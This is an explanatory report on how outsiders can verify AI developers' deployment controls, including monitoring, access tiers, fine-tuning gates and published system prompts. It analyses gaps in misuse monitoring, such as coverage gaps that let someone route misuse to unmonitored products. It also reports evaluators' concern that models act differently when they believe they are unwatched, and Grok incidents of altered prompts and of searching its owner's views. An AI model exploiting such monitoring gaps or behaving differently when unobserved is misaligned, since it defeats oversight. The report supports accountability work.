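# External verification that AI developers maintain their stated deployment controls

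## What deployment controls are, and what it means to verify one

A deployment control is a measure that an AI developer applies around a model in use, rather than training it into the model, to limit what users or the model can do. Developers rely heavily on such measures for closed models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) they do not release. Customers reach a closed model through an app or through an API, the interface by which their own software sends it requests. Every request passes through systems that the developer runs, so the developer can decide who has access, monitor what they ask, and add its own instructions. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance*, a set of recommendations on releasing models, describes the purpose of hosted access as letting the developer restrict access and monitor use to reduce harm.

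The same arrangement hides the controls from everyone else. A customer who sends text and gets text back cannot see whether a filter read the message, or whether last month's instructions to the model still apply. The customer has to rely on the developer's own statement that the control exists and works, which is called a self-attestation. Verification means gathering evidence, independent of the developer's word, that the statement is true.

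### Four controls

An access tier is a class of users who get a model, or a less restricted version of it, after meeting stated conditions. A developer might give the public a model that declines to write working attack code, but give security firms that have proved their identity a version that will write it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and a fine-tuning gate is the set of checks a developer applies when customers fine-tune its model on their own data. Suppose a hospital uploads ten thousand discharge letters to teach a model its house style. The developer checks who the customer is, scans the file for harmful material, runs the training, and then tests the retrained model with dangerous questions before the hospital may use it.

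Monitoring is automated or human review of what users ask and what models do, with a stated response to whatever the review flags. OpenAI's *safety best practices*, a page for companies that build on its API, describes one small component of monitoring. A company can attach a scrambled form of the end user's name or email address to each request, so that abuse can be traced to one person and the company's other users are less likely to lose access because of it.

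The system prompt is the text that the developer or the business running the product places before the user's messages to steer the model. An airline's system prompt might instruct the model to discuss only bookings and to pass complaints to staff.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary rulebook for developers of general-purpose AI. Its examples of safety measures include monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. It also calls for developers to give the system prompt to the EU's AI Office. It has no specific item for fine-tuning gates, but it does call for safety measures that withstand fine-tuning attacks.

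### Why safety claims come to rest on them

A model's behaviour depends on the system around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists what can change while the model stays the same: system prompts, input and output filters, the routing of requests among models, tool access, memory, rate limits and monitoring thresholds. It calls the resulting problem configuration drift. A developer who relaxes one filter, or changes the routing for some users at some hours, can alter the potential for misuse enough to make last month's audit misleading. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model's weights.

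A careful developer has good reason to claim only that a model poses acceptable risk behind particular filters, for particular users, with a particular system prompt. It can argue for that claim, but probably nobody can defend the claim that a model is safe, because that covers every prompt anyone will ever write. Brundage and colleagues accept that strong system-level controls may keep a model with worrying raw capabilities low-risk. The EU code takes the same approach. A developer who signs it must justify why the risks are acceptable, name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and update its report if one of them occurs.

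The reader of such a safety report learns that the risk is acceptable if the controls hold. Even a well-argued report does not establish whether they hold today.

In a statement in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. If he is right, safety cases will have to rely less on tests of a model's behavior and more on the deployment controls around it.

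### Where the question comes from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, posed the question for AI in its present form. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations followed them. The report compares this with flying, where passengers rely on the laws, norms, technologies and institutions surrounding an aircraft maker rather than on its publicity about safety.

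The report focuses on verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which seeks mathematical proof. The report uses four hypothetical people to show why such claims are needed. A user wants to know whether a translation system protects sensitive documents as promised, a regulator wants to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident, an academic wants to study large systems without an industrial computing budget, and a developer wants to know whether its competitors are cutting corners. The report then describes ten mechanisms that might help, including third-party auditing, audit trails and secure hardware.

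The report sets out a case as claims, arguments and evidence, a method borrowed from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries. People tend to leave out the argument. For example, a log file is evidence that monitoring took place only if there is some reason to think that the log is complete and that nobody wrote it afterwards.

Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and they thought many claims about AI were too vague to assess with the limited information publicly available. Several of the lead authors worked at OpenAI, so a developer of closed models helped write the standard by which outsiders now judge such developers. OpenAI wrote in its own summary that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms.

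Verifying a control differs from evaluating a model. Brundage and colleagues (2026) define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of models, systems or the organisations that run them. For example, an evaluator who wants to learn what a model can do may ask the developer to switch the filters off. That option is part of the access the paper sets out for the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of audit depth. The evaluator might find that the model can give real help to someone making a pathogen. This would be a reason to want a filter, but it would not show that the filter is on for the public.

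### The five parts of a claim about a control

A hypothetical developer that announces "We monitor all traffic for biological misuse" is making five claims: that the control exists, matches its description, covers what the developer says it covers, stays in force over time, and has the stated effect. The developer can be wrong about some of these without lying.

Existence is the modest part. Somewhere in the company a program or a person reads messages and looks for biological misuse.

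It is harder to define what it means for a control to match its description, because the description's terms can be ambiguous. "Monitor" could mean that a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort messages) checks each request before the answer goes out, or that staff read a sample the following week. "Biological misuse" could cover any question about anthrax or only step-by-step protocols. An outsider cannot check whether the control matches its description until the developer defines these terms.

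To verify coverage, an auditor has to check that a control applies to all the systems it is said to cover. Frontier companies run many systems besides their best-known product. Brundage and colleagues (2026) mention preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, and custom weights in a data centre that a customer controls. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of examining the most visible or best-behaved system and assuming it represents the rest. For example, an auditor who examined only the chat app could find excellent monitoring there and miss that three other products have none.

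Whether a control is still in force depends on the date it is checked, because a developer can change the control and leave the announcement on its website unchanged. For example, an engineer may raise a classifier's threshold in March because of false alarms, or the developer may replace the classifier with a new one in June.

Outsiders care about the effect of the monitoring, which is whether it catches people who seek help with biological weapons and whether those people then face consequences. A classifier can scan every message and still miss the ones that use code words. It can also flag the right messages without anyone ever reviewing them.

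Suppose a classifier scans 80% of traffic, is in working order 95% of the time, and flags 90% of the misuse it scans. If misuse is spread evenly, the control flags 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 68%, of it. Nearly a third gets through, even though each figure looks good on its own. But misuse is unlikely to be spread evenly. Someone who learns which product the classifier doesn't cover will send everything there, and none of their misuse will be flagged, although the three figures haven't changed. Coverage therefore deserves more scrutiny than its place in the middle of the list suggests.

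Auditors in older fields make similar distinctions. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, includes existence and completeness among the assertions behind a set of accounts. NIST's *security control assessment*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, calls for assessors to determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". That wording presupposes a settled system boundary, but with a closed model the boundary is often in dispute.

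### Who can check which part

Four kinds of outsider might try to verify the hypothetical claim. An ordinary user has only an account, while a document reader can see whatever the developer publishes. An inside reviewer works in the developer's offices or systems under agreed terms, and a regulator can demand records.

| Part of the claim | Ordinary user | Document reader | Inside reviewer | Regulator |
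|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Sometimes, if a blocked message or closed account reveals it | Sees only that the developer asserts it | Yes, by watching it run | Yes, from internal records |
| Matches its description | Rarely | Can judge whether the description is precise enough to test | Yes, by comparing code and settings with the published text | Yes, with staff who can read the records |
| Covers what it should | Can find a gap, cannot rule one out | Can find the exclusions that the documents admit | Yes, given a full list of products | Can demand the list |
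| Stays in force | Only by repeating tests | Can compare dated versions of documents | During the visit, and before it through logs | Through updated reports and further demands |
| Has the stated effect | Can find a failure, cannot measure the rate | Has only the developer's figures | Yes, with planted test cases | Yes, if it runs or commissions tests |

Users are less able to verify a control than the table suggests. If the developer monitors messages without blocking them, a test message gets an ordinary answer, and the user learns nothing about whether the monitor is running. If the model refuses, the refusal may come from its training rather than from a monitor.

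Researchers disagree somewhat about how much an auditor can learn from *black-box access*, which means sending inputs and reading outputs, as any user can. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it is the minimum an auditor needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how that system would behave in practice. That guarantee seems too strong for deployed products. If the developer routes requests differently by user or by hour, as the 2026 paper on auditing describes, the results reflect only what the auditor's account received that day.

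*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes further levels. Grey-box access lets the auditor see some of the system's inner workings. White-box access lets the auditor see all of them, including the weights, and fine-tune the model. "De facto" white-box access lets the auditor run any process on the model without being able to copy it. Outside-the-box access provides information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including source code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. This last kind matters most for the invented claim. The monitor is not in the weights, so an auditor who had all of them still could not tell whether anyone reads the traffic.

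Readers can learn more than they might expect from a developer's routine documentation. OpenAI recommends user identifiers but does not require them, so a reader can infer that OpenAI cannot count on having one for every person who uses a product built on its API. Documents written to reassure readers are less helpful. NPR found that the reports companies issue with new models often give little detail on how evaluators reached their results.

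A regulator starts by reading the developer's own account of its controls, in a fuller version than other readers get. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* give the AI Office a report that describes every safety measure and its limitations, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The regulator can go beyond that account only by asking for something the developer did not choose to include. The European Commission's powers to request information and access to models start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

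The inside reviewer can borrow the walkthrough from financial auditing. In a walkthrough, as the PCAOB uses the term, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin through the company's own systems until it reaches the books, and questions staff at each important step. The inside reviewer would submit a test request for help with a pathogen and follow it through the classifier, the queue, human review and the decision about the account. One walkthrough shows only that the path exists for one product, so the reviewer has to repeat it for every other product to support a claim about all of them.

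### Design and operating effectiveness

Financial and security auditors assess a control's design and operation separately. A control has design effectiveness if it would meet its objective when competent people operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it is operating as designed and the people running it have the authority and competence to do so. For example, the biological monitor might have an excellent classifier but fail in operation because the company disbanded its review team. It could also run all year exactly as designed and still catch almost nothing because its classifier is weak, which is a failure of design.

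This distinction determines how much an audit report is worth. Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025) explains it for SOC reports, the standard American reports on the controls of service companies. A Type 1 report examines the design of controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report examines both design and operation over a period, typically six to twelve months. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the auditor in a Type 2 report gives an opinion on whether the company's description of its system is fair, whether the design was suitable, and whether the controls operated effectively throughout the period. That comes close to the five parts above, but the criteria for SOC 2, the version on data and security, concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so a clean SOC 2 report would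 not by itself show whether the company detects a user asking about pathogens.

Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR. Such testing can support a judgement about a control's design but not about its operation, because the public service has not yet started.

Two of the accountants' rules apply to deployment controls with little change. First, PCAOB notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. One plainly dangerous answer from a model is therefore solid evidence against a promise to block every such answer, but a hundred refusals are only weak evidence that the promise is being kept. PCAOB also allows that an effective control may have some deviations, though this tolerance is better suited to bookkeeping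 errors than to weapons. Second, PCAOB ranks audit methods by how much they ordinarily prove, from least to most: asking the staff, watching them work, inspecting the records, and performing the control again independently. Under the standard, asking alone never provides sufficient evidence that a control is effective.

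## What developers report about their own controls

Almost everything the public knows about the controls around closed models comes from the companies that run them. Reading a company's own account is close to asking its staff, which is never sufficient on its own in the auditors' ranking of methods. Still, some self-attestations commit a company to far more than others, and readers can usually tell which ones from the wording.

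### Where developers describe their controls

Developers publish a system card alongside a new model, mostly to report tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. Some cards also describe the controls around the model. In its card for GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that reviewers and automated classifiers looked for misuse, that users who kept breaking the rules could be warned, suspended or banned, and that the company investigated anomalies in API traffic. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared this card with the one for o3, OpenAI's flagship model in May 2025, and found much less detail about enforcement in the o3 card. In the passage quoted in the Index, OpenAI wrote only that the model can decline to call its image generator when a prompt may break the rules. This is a refusal by the model itself, so it hardly counts as a deployment control.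 OpenAI was probably still monitoring its users, but readers could not tell that from the passage.

Risk reports and risk frameworks describe which dangers a developer takes seriously and which safeguards it relies on. xAI, the maker of Grok, published a draft framework in February 2025. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which collects and scores xAI's public statements, quotes the framework's list of safeguards, including filters on questions about weapons of mass destruction. xAI presented these as examples of what "we may potentially utilize". Google described its access tiers in similarly cautious terms, telling Wan and colleagues that "as appropriate" it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outside testers, then to a small group of users.

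Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model. xAI's policy forbids developing biological weapons. It also forbids getting around xAI's safeguards without the company's permission, so an outsider who tested those safeguards uninvited would break the policy. All 13 companies in the index publish the uses they allow and prohibit, but publishing these rules doesn't show that the companies enforce them.

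Developers publish figures about their controls on transparency pages. When Anthropic launched its Transparency Hub, it chose to report banned accounts, appeals, overturned bans, reports of child sexual abuse material, and government requests for user data. For 2024, it reported between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives, aimed at between 0 and 99 accounts. US law lets companies publish such counts only in bands, so the published range doesn't show whether a company received no orders or 99.

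### A statement about monitoring

In the FAQ that Stanford CRFM quotes, xAI tells users that it "may use automated content classifiers and safety tools" to understand how people use its services and make sure they follow its rules. A limited number of staff may also read conversations for purposes including investigating misuse and improving the model.

This statement barely asserts that the control exists, which is only one of the five parts of a claim about a control. Because it uses the word "may", it would remain true if xAI had switched off every classifier. It also gives too little detail for anyone to check the control, since xAI does not specify the categories of misuse, the share of messages scanned, or whether the classifiers run before or after the model answers.

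xAI offers Grok through the social network X, its own website, phone apps and an API, but it does not report what share of messages the classifiers scan on any of them. A reviewer inside the company could measure that share for each product. The statement also does not say over what period the classifiers ran. To judge their effect, a reader would need to know what share of known misuse they catch, which could be measured with planted test messages, for instance. Stanford CRFM found no enforcement statistics of any kind from xAI.

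xAI's data retention terms provide better evidence for the monitoring. The company tells business customers that it deletes their inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions such as material "flagged as potentially violating" its rules. This implies that something flags business traffic, although how much of it is unknown.

### A count of banned accounts

Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. This can be compared with its figures for late 2024, published in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and for early 2025, published that August (Anthropic, 2025). The figures below for late 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the programmers' site dev.to that cites Anthropic's January 2026 page.

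| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Rules named as grounds for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |

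This is much stronger evidence that a control exists than xAI's sentence. Every banned user knows about the ban, and hundreds of thousands of them appealed. An outsider cannot confirm the total, but a company would have trouble hiding that it had invented its enforcement.

The number of bans is less useful for judging whether enforcement matches its description. Anthropic writes that its Safeguards Team builds detection and monitoring to enforce the Usage Policy, but the listed grounds for bans now also include breaches of the terms of service and of the policy on supported regions. The total could therefore include someone who signed up from a country Anthropic does not serve as well as someone who sought help with a weapon. Anthropic gives no breakdown by reason, so readers can't tell what share of the bans involved dangerous use.

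To judge coverage, a reader would need to know the total number of accounts, how many of the banned accounts were automated sign-ups, and which products the count includes. The unit is also uncertain, because according to the dev.to post a whole company can lose access at once. The evidence on continuity is better, since four consecutive half-yearly totals show that enforcement continued, though a detector could have been down for several weeks without this being visible in a six-month total.

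The effect of banning accounts depends on how many abusive accounts there were. A company that bans a million of its 1.1 million abusive accounts would publish the same number as one that bans a million of its 50 million. The count also leaves out how many banned users came back under a new name.

Without those denominators, outsiders cannot tell why bans rose roughly eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic may have gained users, met a wave of automated sign-ups, improved its detection, or banned more people by mistake. There is some evidence of more mistaken bans. Anthropic reversed bans in 42,000 of 398,000 appeals (about 11%) in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,700 of 52,000 (about 3%) in the previous half-year. However, more lenient reviewers would produce the same change, and appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans, so the error rate among the rest is unknown.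 Anthropic also publishes no estimate of the misuse it missed.

Anthropic's child-safety figures are more informative because the company breaks down the total. It sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. NCMEC can compare Anthropic's count with the number of reports it received. The three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total. Anthropic does not explain the gap, which readers can see only because the company published the breakdown. The explanation is probably harmless, perhaps a category left off the page.

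### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the most systematic attempt to compare what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities published its third edition in December 2025. They scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

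The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on six more from public documents. Two team members then separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could contest the results before publication, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Then came Anthropic with 46, Google with 41, Amazon with 39, OpenAI with 35, DeepSeek with 32, Meta with 31, Alibaba with 26 and Mistral with 18. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14. (One passage of the paper puts Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but only 46 and 31 produce the published average of 40.69.)

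The average had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Some of it came from companies disclosing less. For example, AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, and OpenAI no longer named its computing provider.

Only a handful of the 100 indicators concern the deployment controls that this report covers.

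| Control | Indicator | What earns the point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access tier | Specialized access | Disclosing whether some outsiders get special access | Only Amazon and IBM earned it |
| Access tier | Permitted and prohibited users | Describing who may use the model | All 13 earned it, xAI with its age limits |
| Monitoring | Enforcement process | Describing how the company detects and handles violations | xAI earned it with the "may use" statement |
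| Monitoring | Enforcement frequency | Publishing statistics on enforcement | Anthropic earned it, xAI did not |
| System prompt | System prompt | Publishing the full default text for one product | xAI and Anthropic earned it |
| Fine-tuning gate | None | – | – |

Two of the index's labels could mislead someone looking for evidence about these controls. "Post-deployment Monitoring", on which OpenAI scored 71% and xAI scored zero, covers matters such as bug bounties, incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers, but not whether anyone monitors the traffic. "Mitigations efficacy" covers whether a company has published tests of its safeguards, which only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had done. As worded, though, it refers to safeguards added during post-training, the later stage of building a model. No indicator measures whether a filter or a monitoring team works.

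The index measures what companies disclose, not whether it is true. Stanford CRFM gave xAI the enforcement point, commenting that automated classifiers and human review "suffice", although xAI had not committed to either. Under the scoring rules, a company can also earn that point by announcing that it does not enforce its policy at all. This is reasonable for a transparency index, because customers are better off knowing, but it means that a company with no monitoring can receive the same score as one with excellent monitoring.

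A high score partly reflects the effort a company put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports Wan and colleagues compiled. The researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and they observed that almost every IBM disclosure followed the format of the samples. Low scores also need careful reading. In *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a Stanford HAI summary for general readers, the researchers wrote that xAI shares no information about how it mitigates risks, but their own scoring gave xAI a point for the filters in its draft framework.

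### What security and management certificates cover

Developers also point customers to certificates from outside auditors, which seem to offer an alternative to self-attestation. The two most relevant are SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 42001.

For a SOC 2 Type II report, the auditor might sample employees who left and check that each lost access to the company's systems on time, or sample software changes and look for the required approvals. These tests provide evidence that controls operated effectively, which system cards lack, but the SOC 2 criteria do not require a company to monitor for misuse. In principle, a developer could include its misuse monitoring in the description of its system and have the auditor test it. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had, because companies normally share the full report only with customers and others who have a business reason to read it.

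ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certifier checks that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls to address them, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The company justifies its choice of controls in a document called a statement of applicability. The certificate is therefore evidence that the company has a working process for choosing safeguards. The standard sets no minimum for how many dangerous requests a filter must stop, so a company could follow the process faithfully and still have a weak filter.

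It is easy to confuse protecting a customer's data with protecting against what the customer might do. Stanford CRFM came close to doing so in the index when it awarded xAI the point for "enterprise mitigations" based on features such as single sign-on, support for medical privacy law and a 90-day audit trail. A hospital would have good reason to want these features, but they would not stop a hospital employee from asking Grok how to culture anthrax.

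### How far a developer's word can go

Outsiders cannot check a statement that no observation could contradict. "May" and "as appropriate" make statements uncheckable in this way. So does the wording that Anthropic (2026) uses to introduce a page on its voluntary commitments, where it promises information on how it is "meeting and working towards" them. That phrase covers commitments the company has barely begun to fulfil as well as those it has met in full.

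Precise claims deserve to be taken seriously because they expose a company to contradiction. Employees know whether the review team exists, banned users know what happened to them, and in some places a false statement can bring legal penalties. Anthropic's count of reports to NCMEC deserves more trust than its description of its monitoring, because NCMEC holds the same number. But the risk of contradiction is also likely to make cautious companies avoid precision, and they have little reason to be precise when the index awards the same point for "may use" as for a full account.

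Developers also choose what to report on. Anthropic describes its detection of child abuse material "on our first-party services", which leaves open what happens when people use its models through another company's cloud. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the services subject to that law, which are certain features of its Claude.ai app. Both limits are clearly visible, but a hurried reader may still take a true statement about one product for a statement about all of them.

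Wan and colleagues' results suggest that reputation puts little pressure on the largest developers to disclose. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Reputation should still discourage the worst omissions, because a company that publishes a figure every six months and then drops it invites questions. The same researchers noticed when OpenAI's account of enforcement shrank. Reputation seems to matter more when customers are businesses that ask questions before they buy. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies.

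An honest and thorough developer can still be wrong, because it cannot report a gap that it has not found. In Anthropic's child-safety figures, for example, the classifier found 2,018 cases that hash matching alone would have missed. A company that used only hash matching would have reported about 12,600 cases in good faith. Any cases that both methods missed remain uncounted. IBM and Writer acknowledged a gap in their own information, telling the index's researchers that they lack key data on how much their business customers use their models and for what purposes.

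Outsiders still need developers' own reports, because much of the information exists nowhere else. Only Anthropic can count its accounts or list the reasons for its bans, and only xAI knows what share of Grok's messages its classifiers scan. According to Wan and colleagues, no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, so outsiders lack the most basic denominator for calculating rates. A developer could publish these statistics and break down its bans by reason and product without revealing to attackers how its classifiers work. Outsiders would still have to trust the figures, but the claims would be specific enough to test.

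## Published system prompts

A system prompt is text, so a developer can publish the control itself instead of a description of it. Anyone can then read the instructions and compare versions over time, which they could not do with a monitoring team. Readers still have to take the developer's word that the model receives the published text with nothing added.

### Who publishes, and for which products

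In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' system prompts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI released the weights of their leading models, which lets whoever hosts a model write its prompt, but they did not publish the prompts of their own hosted services. In November the institute reviewed eight developers and found the same two publishing. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers nine developers and still credits only Anthropic and xAI with publishing their prompts.

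The two companies' disclosures differ a good deal.

| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Claude's website, desktop apps and mobile apps | Grok on its own site and on X, including the reply bot and the "Explain" feature |
| API | Not covered | Text that xAI places ahead of API customers' requests |
| Change log | Dated entries for each model | File history on GitHub from May 2025 |
| Latest change | 9 November 2026 | 18 November 2025 (as of September 2026) |
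| Known omissions | Versions for chats with web search, tool descriptions, wording of run-time reminders | Wording that xAI blamed for an incident in July 2025, anything written for Grok 4.5 or 4.6 |

Anthropic's coverage is narrower than the index suggests. Anthropic says on the front page of its log, *System prompts*, that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Anthropic doesn't say how many chats use the published version, so readers can't tell whether it governs most conversations or a small minority.

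The published prompts do not cover the API, which is a larger exclusion. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the prompt log for one model, instructs Claude not to write malicious code, even for education, and lets it explain that claude.ai does not permit this. A business that uses the same model through the API does not get that prompt. Other safeguards may apply there, but the published text is not evidence of them.

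xAI's problem is age. The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2026 that xAI "regularly releases" its prompts, while giving December 2025 as the date of the last update. On GitHub, the code-sharing site where xAI keeps them, the date is 18 November 2025, although the company updated several of its other projects there in August and September 2026. In the meantime it launched Grok 4.6, on 12 August 2026 according to the release list in xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. He didn't explain why he left out xAI, but for the Grok that people use today he was close to right.

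Outsiders can read some instructions even from developers that score zero. In April 2026, Willison quoted the base instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The instructions forbid the model to mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for ChatGPT, which has far more users.

### What a change log is good for

Anthropic published the system prompt for Claude 3 in March 2024 and has kept a public log of its system prompts since August 2024. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had counted 25 updates across 13 models. Several models have more than one entry, so readers can see some of the configuration changes that make old test results misleading. For example, on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two existing models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, saying that Claude need not apologise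 to people who insult it (Willison, 2025).

For his 2026 comparison, Willison used a coding tool to split Anthropic's log into one file per model, ordered by date, so that ordinary software could list every changed line. He found a much longer section on child safety, a new one on eating disorders, and the removal of an instruction to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". He guessed that the new model no longer overused those words. The instruction is back in the Opus 5 prompt. Anthropic's entries for Opus 5 give dates and full text but no reasons, whereas the Future of Life Institute's definition of full transparency includes explaining why a developer made its main choices.

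Readers can also find signs in the log that other controls may have changed. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic told Claude that Fable 5.1, a more powerful model, had additional safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and research on language models. The entry for 9 November, which describes Fable 5.2, lists only biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have dropped the third safeguard, or it may have only shortened the description. A reader can ask about the difference but can't tell from the log which explanation is right.

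### The Grok incidents

xAI began publishing its prompts because of two failures. In the first, which the Future of Life Institute dates to February 2025, a change to the prompt led Grok to suppress answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had acted without authorisation.

The second incident came on 14 May 2025, at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time according to Toolkitly (2025), a site that summarises company announcements. Someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X, and it started to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Grok told users its creators had instructed it to accept the idea as real. xAI apologised, reversed the change and again reported an unauthorised edit by an employee. It promised to publish Grok's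 prompts on GitHub, tighten its review of changes and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

xAI put the prompts on GitHub within days and said it would publish them there from then on, according to a news report reposted by Techyes, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. But the repository's history began after the incident. A commenter on isaacfrond's forum thread *X Reveals Grok System Prompt* pointed out that xAI had uploaded everything in a single step, so nobody could see the South Africa text or when it was added. More generally, the commenter objected that a public repository does not guarantee that the company runs what is in it.

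Two months later, xAI's own account of an incident supported the objection. Grok posted antisemitic tropes in July 2025, and xAI's retrospective blamed a prompt that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Either xAI deployed the text without publishing it, or the text was somewhere the repository did not cover. In either case, someone who had read every published version would have been wrong about what prompt Grok was running under.

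The headline of Willison's post concerns a different claim, which he later weakened. He had relayed an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, the version on a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its prompt. In a first update he wrote that this might be a display bug, since the prompt contains markup that the app seemed to render badly. A second update undercut that explanation, because the text that another user had obtained from Heavy might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching the web. The post therefore does not establish that xAI was hiding Heavy's prompt, but neither update affects the missing sentence.

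xAI responded to its July troubles mostly by rewriting the prompt. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion and Israel. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) follows the changes. By 13 July xAI had added an instruction that Grok should not base its preferences on its developers' public statements, with a note that a fix to the model itself was on the way. By 15 July the prompt required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI announced that it had shared the details on GitHub.

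Willison asked xAI to recommit to openness and to have the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job". xAI later expanded the repository to include the text it adds to API requests, which Anthropic's log lacks. xAI probably never automated the updates, since the repository went ten months without one.

Grok 4's searches for Musk's views also show that a published prompt may explain little about a model's behavior. The published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, only one to use sources representing all sides of a contentious question. According to The Decoder, Willison thinks the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide. If he is right, even a complete and current prompt would have given readers no warning of the searches.

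### How an accurate prompt can be incomplete

A published prompt is usually a template. When a conversation begins, software fills in the blanks and sends the result to the model. Some blanks are harmless, such as the one for the date and time in the Opus 5 prompt. Others change what the model can do. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, an article on a Chinese developer site, contains a copy of xAI's May 2025 files that includes one switch for search and another for memory. Turning on search adds a statement that Grok can search the web and X, and turning on memory adds instructions about past conversations. Two switches make four possible prompts, and ten would make 1,024. A reader can see every branch but can't tell which one applied to a particular user on a particular day.

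A developer could close most of this gap by publishing a list of the template's blanks, the values each can take, and what determines those values. It could also show users the finished prompt for their own conversations, so they could check it against the template without seeing anyone else's personal information.

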